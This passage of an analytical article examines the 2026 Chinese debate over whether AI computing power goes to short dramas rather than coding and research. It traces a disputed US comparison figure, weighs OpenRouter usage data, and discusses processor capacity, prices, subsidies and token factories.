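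## The comparison with the United States

COL's figures became famous because people compared them with an American one. In this comparison, China uses 55% of its tokens for short dramas and video, while the United States uses 58% for programming, research and business automation. Chinese reporters could trace the 58% only to a post by an overseas blogger. The two countries may still differ, since American companies pay heavily for AI coding tools and ByteDance's cloud company earns much of its model revenue from video. But most of the arguments rely on usage data from an international marketplace for developers, which doesn't measure domestic use in either country.

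### Where the 58% came from

On 13 October, Sanyan Caijing attributed the comparison to an internet user on a foreign site. In that version, the 58% covered programming, research and development, and enterprise automation. Five days later, the commentator She Zongming wrote in the Beijing News that it covered code generation and enterprise automation, without mentioning research. The figure was still 58%, although a measured share would normally fall when it no longer includes one of its activities.

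She found that neither the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) nor the consultancies McKinsey and Gartner had published the figure. A Beijing News reporter could not find an accurate source either, and the Global Times could find no authoritative one. In *Who is creating the conflict over token consumption?* (2026), Shanghai Securities News traced the number to a remark by an overseas blogger, whom it doesn't name, that Chinese accounts had passed from one to another. Three days later, Tide News reported the same origin in *"America does research, China makes feel-good dramas"?* (2026), but in almost identical words, so it may not have investigated separately.

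TMTPost's contributor offers a possible explanation for the 58% figure. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. According to the contributor, programming and "technology" each made up 29% of the tokens that OpenAI's models processed there in late 2025, which adds up to 58%. If the blogger used these numbers, they cover only one company's models on one marketplace, and the blogger relabeled "technology" as research and business automation.

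The match could also be a coincidence. The investor Tunguz (2025) reports that programming accounted for 60% of the use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter and 45% of the use of xAI's. A search through American companies would therefore turn up several similar percentages.

OpenRouter's task shares cover only language models, while COL's figures include video. Without video, software development's 15 points become a third of COL's remaining 45, slightly more than the 29% for programming on OpenAI's models. COL's data are too poor to show that Chinese users do more coding, but much of the gap between 15% and 58% may come from counting video in COL's total and adding "technology" to programming in the 58%.

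### Gunpowder and fireworks

Qian traces the fireworks line to a complaint about gunpowder in Lu Xun's 1933 essay "The Benefits and Harms of Electricity", written when China faced foreign aggression. The modern version replaces religious firecrackers with fireworks, which turns a complaint about superstition into one about entertainment.

AI dramas were an easy target because, as Qian puts it, they are everywhere and widely despised. Chinese media and public figures call them "braindead" and shoddily made. Qian blames this contempt on an obsession with usefulness that can make even rest feel like a personal failing. People watch the dramas to escape that pressure and then feel ashamed of it.

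She Zongming gives a more political reason. For years the Chinese public has heard about "stranglehold" technologies, those for which the country depends on foreign suppliers, such as chips, lithography machines and operating systems. Many people expected AI to help with genomes, nuclear reactors and other hard problems. Instead they read that, while advanced processors were scarce, the largest use of AI was making stories about domineering chief executives.

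### The case for a real difference

TMTPost's contributor rejects both percentages but argues that Chinese AI use does lean towards content and American use towards code. Most of the contributor's evidence is financial. Microsoft reported 50 million users of its coding assistant GitHub Copilot in July 2026, although its last published count of paying subscribers was about 4.7 million. Press reports put the annualised revenue of the coding tool Cursor at about $100 million in early 2025 and more than $4 billion in June 2026. Companies pay for such tools because they save expensive engineers' time. A Chinese drama studio, by contrast, keeps only 4% to 7% of a drama's takings, and about 70% goes on advertising.

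These numbers show that America has a large market for coding tools, but they provide little information about China's, because the contributor compares American coding with Chinese drama. Some information on Chinese coding is available. *Caijing* magazine's *The token economy: China's ledger* (2026) reports that by August the leading Chinese technology companies were each typically using tens of trillions of tokens a month, at a cost of hundreds of millions of yuan. One engineer's tokens cost more than 20,000 yuan ($2,800) a month. *Caijing* doesn't give a national share for coding, and some of this spending may go to American models.

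She Zongming also accepts that the two industries have different priorities. American AI companies have investors who will fund years of losses and customers who are used to paying for software. Most Chinese AI companies have to find paying customers quickly, and they can find them in China's huge market for short dramas and online shopping. In one example reported by Tide News, the manager of an unnamed platform that sells tokens said its main customers were foreign-trade service companies and AI drama studios, while technology companies were mostly still running small tests. A count of that platform's tokens might closely resemble COL's.

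Both sides of the debate have relied on the idea that coding uses very few tokens. She cites an industry estimate that a team of eight to ten developers uses 3 to 5 million tokens in a week of intensive work, while ten minutes of AI drama takes 80 to 120 million. TMTPost's contributor repeats the estimate for developers, and the Global Times also says coding uses few tokens.

That estimate is badly out of date for programmers who use agents. According to *Caijing*, building one application with an agent such as Claude Code takes hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens. One of the magazine's researchers used an average of more than 400 million a day in July, for research and analysis as well as programming. That daily average is at least 80 times the estimate's weekly figure for a whole team. Most of an agent's tokens are repeated input, and in *Caijing*'s typical case 96% come from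 the cache. Cached tokens still count toward the total, so coding can produce enormous totals too.

TMTPost's contributor also cites CAICT's estimate that a million tokens create about $0.01 of value in consumer uses and up to $1,000 in industrial ones, such as drug development. The lower figure can't describe AI dramas, because studios paying Seedance 2.0's price of about $6.40 per million tokens would get back less than 0.2% of what they spend on tokens. Most dramas lose money, but an industry losing that much would not have released half a million titles in ten months.

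### The official replies

On 21 October *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an online commentary titled *Turning "gunpowder" into "fireworks"?* (2026). The commentary argued that the comparison ignored differences in totals, definitions and samples. It said token use is more like a record of what the market buys than a full account of what a country invests in AI.

The commentary then listed Chinese work on harder problems. The government's AI plan of August 2025 puts science first among its priority actions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a large model for research, and scientists use AI in work on nuclear fusion and early-stage drug development. These examples refute the idea that China uses AI only for entertainment, but they can't settle a dispute about priorities because they don't show how much computing power the projects receive or whether American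 research receives more.

The online version also defended AI dramas, saying that it was a mistake to see them as pretty but useless and that video models now help to train factory workers and test self-driving systems. *People's Daily* printed a shorter version on 30 October. It omits this defence and a sentence explaining that video naturally uses many tokens, but updates the number of countries using a Chinese weather-warning system from seven to eight. The editors may have needed space, but the cut also fits the broadcasting regulator's cooler attitude to AI dramas.

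The Global Times editorial of 28 October defends mass entertainment more directly, arguing that heavy use spreads the cost of running models over more customers, pays for research and shows engineers which problems matter. Shanghai Securities News and She Zongming compare this with Nvidia, which grew by selling graphics processors to gamers before those processors became the basis of modern AI. Nvidia's history shows that entertainment can finance important technology. Whether short dramas do so depends on how much of the revenue reaches model developers and what they spend it on, and the editorial gives no figures for either.

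The Global Times argues that China has not neglected research, citing a 2024 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization that ranked China first in AI papers, citations and patents. It also cites usage figures from OpenRouter, where Chinese models handled about two thirds of the tokens and coding had grown to about half of all use.

### What OpenRouter can show

Aubakirova and colleagues had records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They saw which model each customer used and how many tokens it processed, but not what anyone wrote. To sort usage by task, OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and answers through a Google text classifier, which read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. OpenRouter sampled only customers who had agreed to share data in exchange for a discount.

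A chart in OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025), the web version of the study, shows programming rising from 11% of tokens in May 2025 to about 50% in November. The Global Times editorial describes almost the same rise but places it between February and September 2026. The editorial probably has the wrong dates, unless coding's share collapsed over the winter and then recovered. She Zongming dates the 11% to early 2025, before the study's task data begin.

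The same study found an "outsized popularity" of role-play, in which users act out stories or conversations with a model. The category includes adult material. a16z, which published the study with OpenRouter, asks why role-play is "so dominant across models". Entertainment is therefore also a major use of language models on a marketplace where most model developers were not Chinese at the time.

Chinese models have since taken over much of OpenRouter's traffic. The table includes Goldman Sachs figures reported in Dong's *72% of token consumption but only 27% of spending* (2026) and figures from the brokerage CLSA reported in Eastmoney's *Chinese models take 65% of token consumption* (2026).

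| Period | Source | Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues | 13% on average (open models only) |
| Mid-September 2026 | Goldman Sachs | About 69% |
| September 2026 | CLSA | About 65% |
| 5 to 11 October 2026 | Jiemian | At least 50% |

The October figure is lower because it includes only models high enough in OpenRouter's rankings to be listed. Jiemian reports 86.7 trillion tokens for the listed Chinese models and 19 trillion for the listed American ones, out of 172 trillion in all. The remaining tokens, almost 40% of the total, went to models that Jiemian doesn't assign to a country.

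Chinese models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens. CLSA found that they received 30% of the spending in September. The average token on other models therefore brought in about 4.3 times as much as one on a Chinese model, which is consistent with CLSA's estimate that Chinese models are about 80% cheaper than American ones.

None of this describes how people in China use AI. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, has said that American companies use Chinese models disproportionately often for agents, which means much of the "Chinese" traffic comes from American customers. Likewise, Chinese programmers who use Claude add to the American total. Aubakirova and colleagues located customers by billing address and found that more than half of the use came from outside the United States.

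The share of American use that went to coding can't be calculated from the overall coding share either. Suppose American customers accounted for 45% of OpenRouter's tokens and coding for 50%. American customers could have used all their tokens for coding, with customers elsewhere supplying the other five percentage points. They could also have done no coding, with customers elsewhere supplying the full 50%. Only a breakdown of tasks by country would narrow this range.

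OpenRouter is also small. It processed 172 trillion tokens in one week in October, or about 25 trillion a day, which is 5% of CAICT's total for China alone in June. Its data exclude the use of ChatGPT, Doubao or coding tools directly through their makers. According to Dong, OpenRouter's token use grew 27-fold between November 2025 and September 2026, so a 58% share from late 2025 would be weak evidence of how even OpenRouter was used a year later.

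### Video in the two countries

OpenAI's decision to end Sora is the clearest sign that American and Chinese companies treat AI video differently. ByteDance, by contrast, had drama studios ready to buy Seedance and could show their work on its own apps. Kuaishou continued to compete with ByteDance through Kling.

But Sora's closure doesn't show that American companies had used little computing power for video. Sora was only one company's service, and it may have been using a lot of computing power, since high computing costs are a reason to close a product.

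ByteDance's 10% is the most useful figure for a comparison because it is a share of computing power, not tokens. An equivalent figure from OpenAI or Google would allow a direct comparison between companies. Each company's total computing power would also matter. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud spending for 2025 at $16.3 billion, so even a 5% share for video would have come to more than $800 million.

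### What a fair comparison would need

The first requirement is a consistent rule for deciding which country a token belongs to. She Zongming told Tide News that the tokens Chinese people use and the tokens China consumes are different quantities. The three obvious rules give different answers in ordinary cases:

| Case | By the model's developer | By the user's location | By the data centre's location |
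|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer in Hangzhou uses Claude | United States | China | Probably outside China |
| A company in Texas runs a DeepSeek model on an American cloud service | China | United States | United States |
| Runjian's foreign customer sends requests to Nanning | Depends on the model | Outside China | China |

For a claim about what a country does with AI, it is best to assign use to countries by the user's location, but the data centre's location matters more for a claim about how a country uses its processors. The October headlines were about national computing power, while the coding figures cited in response mostly assigned use by the country of the model's developer.

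The unit of measurement can change the result just as much. *Caijing* reports that an ordinary chatbot question takes a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question that takes 1,000 tokens, and one programmer has an agent build an application using 500 million tokens. Coding is then 0.1% of the tasks and 99.8% of the tokens. The same usage would look mostly casual in a survey of conversations and mostly like programming in a token count.

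Processor hours would be a better unit than tokens or conversations, especially if companies also reported which type of processor they used. For a proper comparison, the largest providers in both countries would need to publish these hours for the same months, including their own research and separating text from video. They would also need to classify tasks the same way and give totals as well as percentages. For example, COL's 15% share for coding is 21 trillion tokens a day of China's March total. If Americans used fewer than 36 trillion tokens a day in total, then even if 58% of that went to coding, it would be less than the 21 trillion in China.

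## Whether short dramas take computing power from other uses

If Chinese studios made fewer AI dramas, some processors would become free, but probably few of them would go to research. China is short of advanced AI processors but has idle lower-grade ones that researchers could already rent. Dramas seem to compete for the advanced processors mainly with other commercial services and, inside companies such as ByteDance, with other models. Nobody outside ByteDance can measure this competition, because the company doesn't publish which processors run Seedance.

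### Idle, full and newly built capacity

APPSO disputes the idea that computing power is a fixed supply from which dramas take a share before programmers and scientists get theirs. A processor does work only when someone sends it a request. Without dramas, the same machines might do something else or stand idle.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 processors and short dramas use 200 of them. The effect of ending the dramas depends on what the other 800 are doing and who paid for them.

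| Situation | With dramas | Without dramas | Change for other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the centre is idle | 200 for dramas, 300 for others, 500 idle | 300 for others, 700 idle | None |
| The centre is full and has a waiting list | 200 for dramas, 800 for others | 1,000 for others | 200 more |
| The centre is full, and drama revenue paid for 250 of its processors | 200 for dramas, 800 for others | 750 for others; the centre never bought the rest | 50 fewer |

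When there is a waiting list, the 200 processors go to whoever is next. If researchers account for a tenth of the waiting demand, they get 20.

The loss of 50 in the last row assumes that the centre could buy its extra processors without leaving fewer for other buyers. If the country can obtain only a fixed number, some other company would have bought those 250 processors. Without the dramas, other users across the country would then have 200 more, the same number as in the full centre.

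### How busy China's data centres are

APPSO suggests that dramas may be using idle machines, citing a Reuters estimate that some Chinese computing centres use only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Reuters (2025) published the estimate on 25 July 2025, more than six months before Seedance 2.0 came out. It came from four unnamed sources and concerned the thousands of centres that local governments had backed in a building boom since 2022.

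Investors and local governments had often built these centres without checking demand, expecting the state to be the customer. State investment in them rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents that Reuters reviewed. Many centres in the remote west responded too slowly for uses such as financial trading, and many had a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips that was hard to run as one system. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist by the Australian policy institute ASPI, also describes overcapacity after the boom.

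A slow connection matters little for generating video. Many western centres missed the target of keeping delay to 20 milliseconds, but a five-second clip can take two minutes to generate. Drama producers could therefore use some of this spare capacity more easily than a trading firm could, provided the video model runs on the chips there.

By the summer of 2026, rising token use was causing shortages of advanced capacity, according to Liang's *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026), in the trade publication Digitimes. Some lower- and mid-grade capacity remained underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak links between suppliers and customers. Huxiu's *Token factories explained* (2026) says that Nvidia cards that had once been hard to sell were in demand, and that electricity for data centres was in short supply. The Reuters estimate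 therefore can't show that the processors dramas use today would otherwise be idle.

American export controls make the shortage harder to fix, because they restrict sales of the most advanced AI processors to Chinese companies. Renting them in foreign data centres has been one way around this, but American rules now restrict that too. KrASIA reports that ByteDance trails OpenAI and Google in the number and quality of its processors. For advanced processors, then, the example of the full centre is probably closer to reality than the other two.

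### Queues and prices

Seedance 2.0 was clearly short of capacity when it launched. During the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, users of ByteDance's apps waited up to ten hours for a 12- to 15-second video, according to KrASIA. DoNews's *Price rises alongside price cuts* (2026) reports that some waited 24 hours.

ByteDance then raised prices on Jimeng, its video app. It cut subscribers' monthly credits and in April began selling a way to skip the queue. One creator calculated that the price of a 15-second video had risen from about 0.65 yuan to as much as 5.03 yuan. DoNews attributes the increases to scarce computing power. They could also reflect a lack of serious rivals, since outside estimates of Seedance 2.0's gross margin were high. The news outlet LatePost reported 70%, while several AI practitioners told 36Kr they put it at 90%. Volcengine's head, Tan Daize, said the real margin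 was lower.

At the same time, from April to June, Kuaishou offered Kling's higher-paying members 20% off. A company whose processors were all busy would have had little reason to offer a discount, so the worst shortage was probably at ByteDance rather than across the whole video industry. The people in ByteDance's queue were also waiting to make videos, so fewer dramas would have shortened their wait but would not have directly given laboratories more computing power.

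By September ByteDance was looking for customers. TMTPost's *AI short-drama market peaks, Seedance starts cutting prices* (2026) quotes a reseller who could offer Seedance 2.0 for as little as 55% of list price. The reseller blamed the discount on competition from H3, the video model MiniMax had released in July. A person close to ByteDance said Seedance's revenue had recently begun to fall, and people in the drama business described layoffs and pay cuts.

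However, the regulator's counts rose by about 120,000 titles in September and October, or 60,000 a month, compared with an average of 54,000 a month from January to August. Studios may have moved some work to cheaper models instead of making fewer dramas. If so, the queue at one company could disappear while the industry's total processor use stayed the same or grew.

### Which processors dramas need

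DataEye's Liu Zun argues that dramas and research mostly use different processors. Liu told China Newsweek that many steps in drama production run on general models and mid- or low-grade processors, while research and training large models require high-end ones. Companies also buy processors for training and inference separately, at different costs. Liu accepts that dramas raise the price of inference and compete for it with other services, such as AI-written web novels.

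Video generation suits cheaper processors in one respect, because it depends less on fast memory than chatbots do. An entrepreneur interviewed for the 36Kr article in KrASIA said this makes Chinese-made chips good enough to run video models. ByteDance measured the speed of Seedance 1.0 on the L20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under earlier export limits. H3 can run on consumer graphics cards, according to TMTPost.

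Seedance 2.0 probably needs more memory. KrASIA reports that Zeng Yan, the head of Seedance, wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters, while some colleagues thought about 100 billion would be safer. ByteDance's research leaders backed Zeng, but the article doesn't give the final size. At one byte per parameter, 200 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. An L20 has 48 gigabytes of memory, so a model that size would need at least five L20s just to hold its parameters.

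Studios that want lifelike actors have been reluctant to give up the best model. One leading drama company told 36Kr that it made 90% of its output with Seedance 2.0. Another company spent 150,000 yuan on equipment to run H3 itself. Some clips took almost two hours, including rework, and the company decided to keep buying Seedance. Liu's claim therefore seems more accurate for cartoons and simple shots than for the lifelike dramas that use the most tokens.

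The division between training and inference is also less strict than Liu suggests. Companies may buy processors for the two purposes separately, but an advanced Nvidia processor can do either, and an owner such as ByteDance can reassign it. Much research also involves inference, as Z.ai's methods show. A fall in drama production could therefore free processors for research, if their owner chose to use them that way.

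### What dramas pay for

A studio founder told TMTPost that an ordinary AI drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan, and that the studio won't spend more than a third of that on computing. If all 430,000 titles released from January to August had cost that much, and studios had spent a third of it on computing, the computing would have cost about 7 to 11 billion yuan in total. If the dramas used 0.6% of the national total of tokens, the lowest estimate, those tokens would cost about 9 billion yuan at Seedance 2.0's list price.

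That would be more than the roughly 6 billion yuan that Z.ai and MiniMax together spend on computing in eight months. But studios' payments include their suppliers' profit. At a gross margin of 70%, the computing would have cost the suppliers about 2 to 3.5 billion yuan, or a third to somewhat over half of the two companies' spending. Moving all of the computing used for short dramas to research would make a noticeable difference to a few laboratories, but probably not to China as a whole.

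The main argument that dramas help is that suppliers can spend the other 70% on new processors or better models. Seedance already brings in more than half of Volcengine's revenue from selling access to models. Tan told 36Kr that language models should become the main source of revenue later, so ByteDance has a reason to invest its video profits in them. But ByteDance hasn't published how it uses the money, and its advertising business could pay for research without dramas.

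Chinese studios don't provide all of Seedance's revenue either. TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026) cites a 36Kr report that customers outside China now provide 50%, though some of them may also make short dramas.

Supporters also say that heavy use makes AI cheaper, and the Global Times points out that some Chinese video models now cost less than one yuan per second. Prices have fallen for some models. In June ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 Mini at about 0.5 yuan per second, half the price of the full version.

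Prices are difficult to interpret because a price cut can reflect either a saving in computing power or a lower profit margin. *ByteDance opens a budget video model API* (Yeh, 2026) reports that Seedance 2.5 Flash, released in November, costs 34% less per token than the full Seedance 2.5 and generates video almost twice as fast. The higher speed suggests that Flash uses less computing power. In China it costs 0.99 yuan per second, about what Seedance 2.0 cost in the spring, and ByteDance says it follows instructions better and produces better movement and sound than 2.0. By contrast, the September discounts on Seedance came from competition and may have reduced ByteDance's profit without reducing the computing power used.

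Drama studios could also help developers by showing them where their models fail. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says that after Seedance 2.0, users began to expect a finished work instead of a single clip. Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of video at once, accepts up to 50 reference files and lets users edit particular moments. These features would help a studio keep a character's face and clothes consistent, although the announcement mentions film and advertising, not short dramas.

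People involved with Seedance told 36Kr that training data mattered most to its success, so feedback was probably not the main reason. ByteDance bought much of that data from film and television companies and used almost nothing from Douyin, where many of the dramas appear.

The evidence is weakest for robotics and simulation. A video model that has learned how people and objects move might help to train a robot or test a self-driving car. Seedance learned partly from recordings of games and scenes of indoor spaces, which could help with this. But a model can make a pushed cup look convincing in a drama without predicting its movement accurately enough to train a robot. *People's Daily* says that video models already help with tests of self-driving systems, but it doesn't connect this with drama revenue or feedback. Neither the *Global Times* nor APPSO gives an example of short dramas helping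 to improve a robot.

### What follows the quickest revenue

APPSO defends dramas as a source of new demand but also warns that in a market, processors go to whoever places orders, however valuable the knowledge another use might produce. If scarce chips, electricity and public money keep going to dramas and displace other work, APPSO says, the country will have to decide how to divide these resources.

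The clearest example of competition for chips comes from inside ByteDance. At the end of 2025, Zeng wanted to train a larger video model, but training chips were scarce. According to KrASIA, a senior executive told the team at dinner that the company could find them. The article doesn't say which other project had to wait. Seedance 2.0 had not yet earned anything, so drama revenue was not the reason, but the model's later success makes a similar request easier to approve. ByteDance still gives its language models priority over video.

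Investors and staff have moved towards video as well. Kling raised almost $3 billion in July at a valuation of $18 billion, according to DoNews, and Alibaba's competing model came from a team that included Kling's former technical head. At ByteDance, more than 1,000 people evaluate data for Seedance alone, though its core group has only about a dozen algorithm engineers. Some of these people might otherwise have worked on language models or robots, but others specialize in video and would probably have stayed in that field.

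Pursuing quick revenue can slow research even within video AI, as Kuaishou's experience shows. In 2025 its leaders made earning money from its video model, Kling, an important goal and invested less in the next model, KrASIA reports. A rival model, Seedance 2.0, then took much of Kling's market.

Electricity is a smaller concern at the national level. In the test by Delavande and colleagues, one H100 took 1,875 seconds to generate a five-second clip with Wan. At its full power of 700 watts, the processor would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours in that time. If every drama token took as much energy as the tokens in that clip, the dramas from January to August would have used between 1 billion kilowatt-hours, on the lowest token estimate, and 12 billion, on Qian's. China uses more than 10 trillion a year, so even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of its consumption over eight months. Cooling and other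 equipment might double the dramas' share. A particular data centre can still run short of power, which may be what Huxiu means by a tight supply.

### Token factories in Zhengzhou and Beijing

Some token factories, which sell tokens instead of renting out processors by the hour, are aimed at drama studios. Local governments support several token factories or their customers.

APPSO describes a token factory in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, intended to serve more than 3,000 local short-drama companies. The developer appears to be Jiechuang, a listed technology company working with a subsidiary of Yuxin, a state-owned Henan group. Securities Times's *Jiechuang plans several specialised token factories* (2026) lists a wider range of intended customers, including government departments, advertising platforms and makers of short AI videos.

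Jiechuang already has paying customers for a token factory designed for short dramas, according to CNFOL's *From "selling computing power" to "selling tokens"* (2026). The article doesn't say where that factory is, and it describes the Zhengzhou project as still under development. The service offers open models such as H3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, so a machine bought for dramas could also be used to write code.

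Jiechuang is the best available example of drama demand leading a company to add capacity. In July it announced plans to buy up to 10 billion yuan of equipment, mainly for its cloud business. It hasn't said how much of the equipment is for dramas. If the purchase includes scarce advanced processors, other buyers may have to go without. Neither Jiechuang's statements nor APPSO's article mentions a subsidy for the Zhengzhou factory, although the state-owned partner gives it a form of public backing.

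Henan is also supporting research and industry in Zhengzhou, the same city as the drama factory. Henan Daily's *Henan builds a new vehicle for the "token economy"* (2026) reports that China Telecom's Henan branch launched a separate token platform there in September under the guidance of three provincial agencies. The platform offers government bodies, companies and research institutes more than 120 models and computing power for training.

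A Xinhua article about short dramas describes Beijing's first token factory, in the Yizhuang development zone, as a supplier to creators. Beijing Daily's *Beijing's first token factory opens* (2026) puts its output at 1.4 trillion tokens a day, about 0.3% of the national total for June. The factory completes half of its tasks within six seconds, which is very fast for video, so most of its work is probably text or images.

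Yizhuang subsidises the customers directly. Under rules published in August, it pays half the token costs of companies that put AI to practical use, up to 5 million yuan each. Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing development area backs the whole token industry* (2026) adds that companies working on models can get back 30% of the cost of renting computing power, up to 20 million yuan. A second token factory in the zone has state funding, according to Huaqiao Net's *Yizhuang issues Beijing's first "token economy" policy* (2026).

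These rules give priority to industries such as commercial spaceflight and car manufacturing and don't single out dramas, although Xinhua says the zone's vouchers also lower costs for small studios. The yearly budget for model and token vouchers is 100 million yuan, enough to give 20 companies the maximum of 5 million yuan each. At Seedance 2.0's list price, the whole budget would buy about 2.2 trillion tokens, less than 1% of what China used on a single day in June. City-wide measures from July also encourage districts to issue token vouchers, but mainly to spread the use of AI agents (TMTPost, 2026).

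One scheme is specifically for video. In November, an audiovisual centre in Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 100,000 yuan in tokens to promising works and projects, according to Beijing Daily's *Audiovisual centre offers token support* (2026). That is more than an ordinary AI drama costs to make. At Seedance 2.0's price, the full amount would pay for about 420 minutes of finished 720p video, assuming four seconds are generated for each second kept.

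A token subsidy lets a studio bid for processors it couldn't otherwise afford, so it can push out an unsubsidised user when capacity is short. Yizhuang's rules limit this effect by offering the same help to manufacturers and model developers. Chaoyang's scheme favours video, but its grants are small. Beijing has an obvious reason to support short dramas, since the city produces about 60% of China's output by value, but the national regulator wants the number of AI dramas to stop growing.

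### Pleasure and usefulness

Even if ending the dramas would free processors for research, someone would still have to decide whether that was worth it. Critics treat the answer as obvious. Qian collected insults from Chinese media and public figures, including "intellectually deficient". The answer would be obvious if the dramas had no value, because any other use of the processors would then be an improvement.

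Official defenders of the dramas, including the Global Times in its editorial, mostly accept that technology has to be useful and promise that the dramas will bring industrial benefits. Critics can therefore attack the dramas whenever those benefits fail to appear, and so far they have not appeared in robotics.

Qian blames the contempt for dramas on an obsession with usefulness, and says the pleasure people take in them "should not have to justify itself by being useful". On this view, a tired worker's enjoyment of a revenge story has value even if the story never helps improve a robot. Qian does agree that the poor quality of many dramas deserves criticism.

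This argument doesn't show how many processors dramas should get. Medical research might still be a better use of a scarce processor, and people can enjoy dramas filmed with actors instead. The argument also gives little support for making the great majority of AI dramas, which provide very little pleasure because hardly anyone watches them.

Studios can't tell in advance which dramas will succeed, though, so some of the computing used on failures is needed to produce the hits. Suppose each drama lasts 100 minutes, studios generate four seconds of 720p video for each second they keep, and one title in 200 reaches 100 million plays. Making all 200 takes about 104 billion tokens. Even if the other 199 had no viewers, that would be roughly 1,000 tokens for each play of the hit, the same number as two chatbot answers, although the video tokens could take many times more computing.
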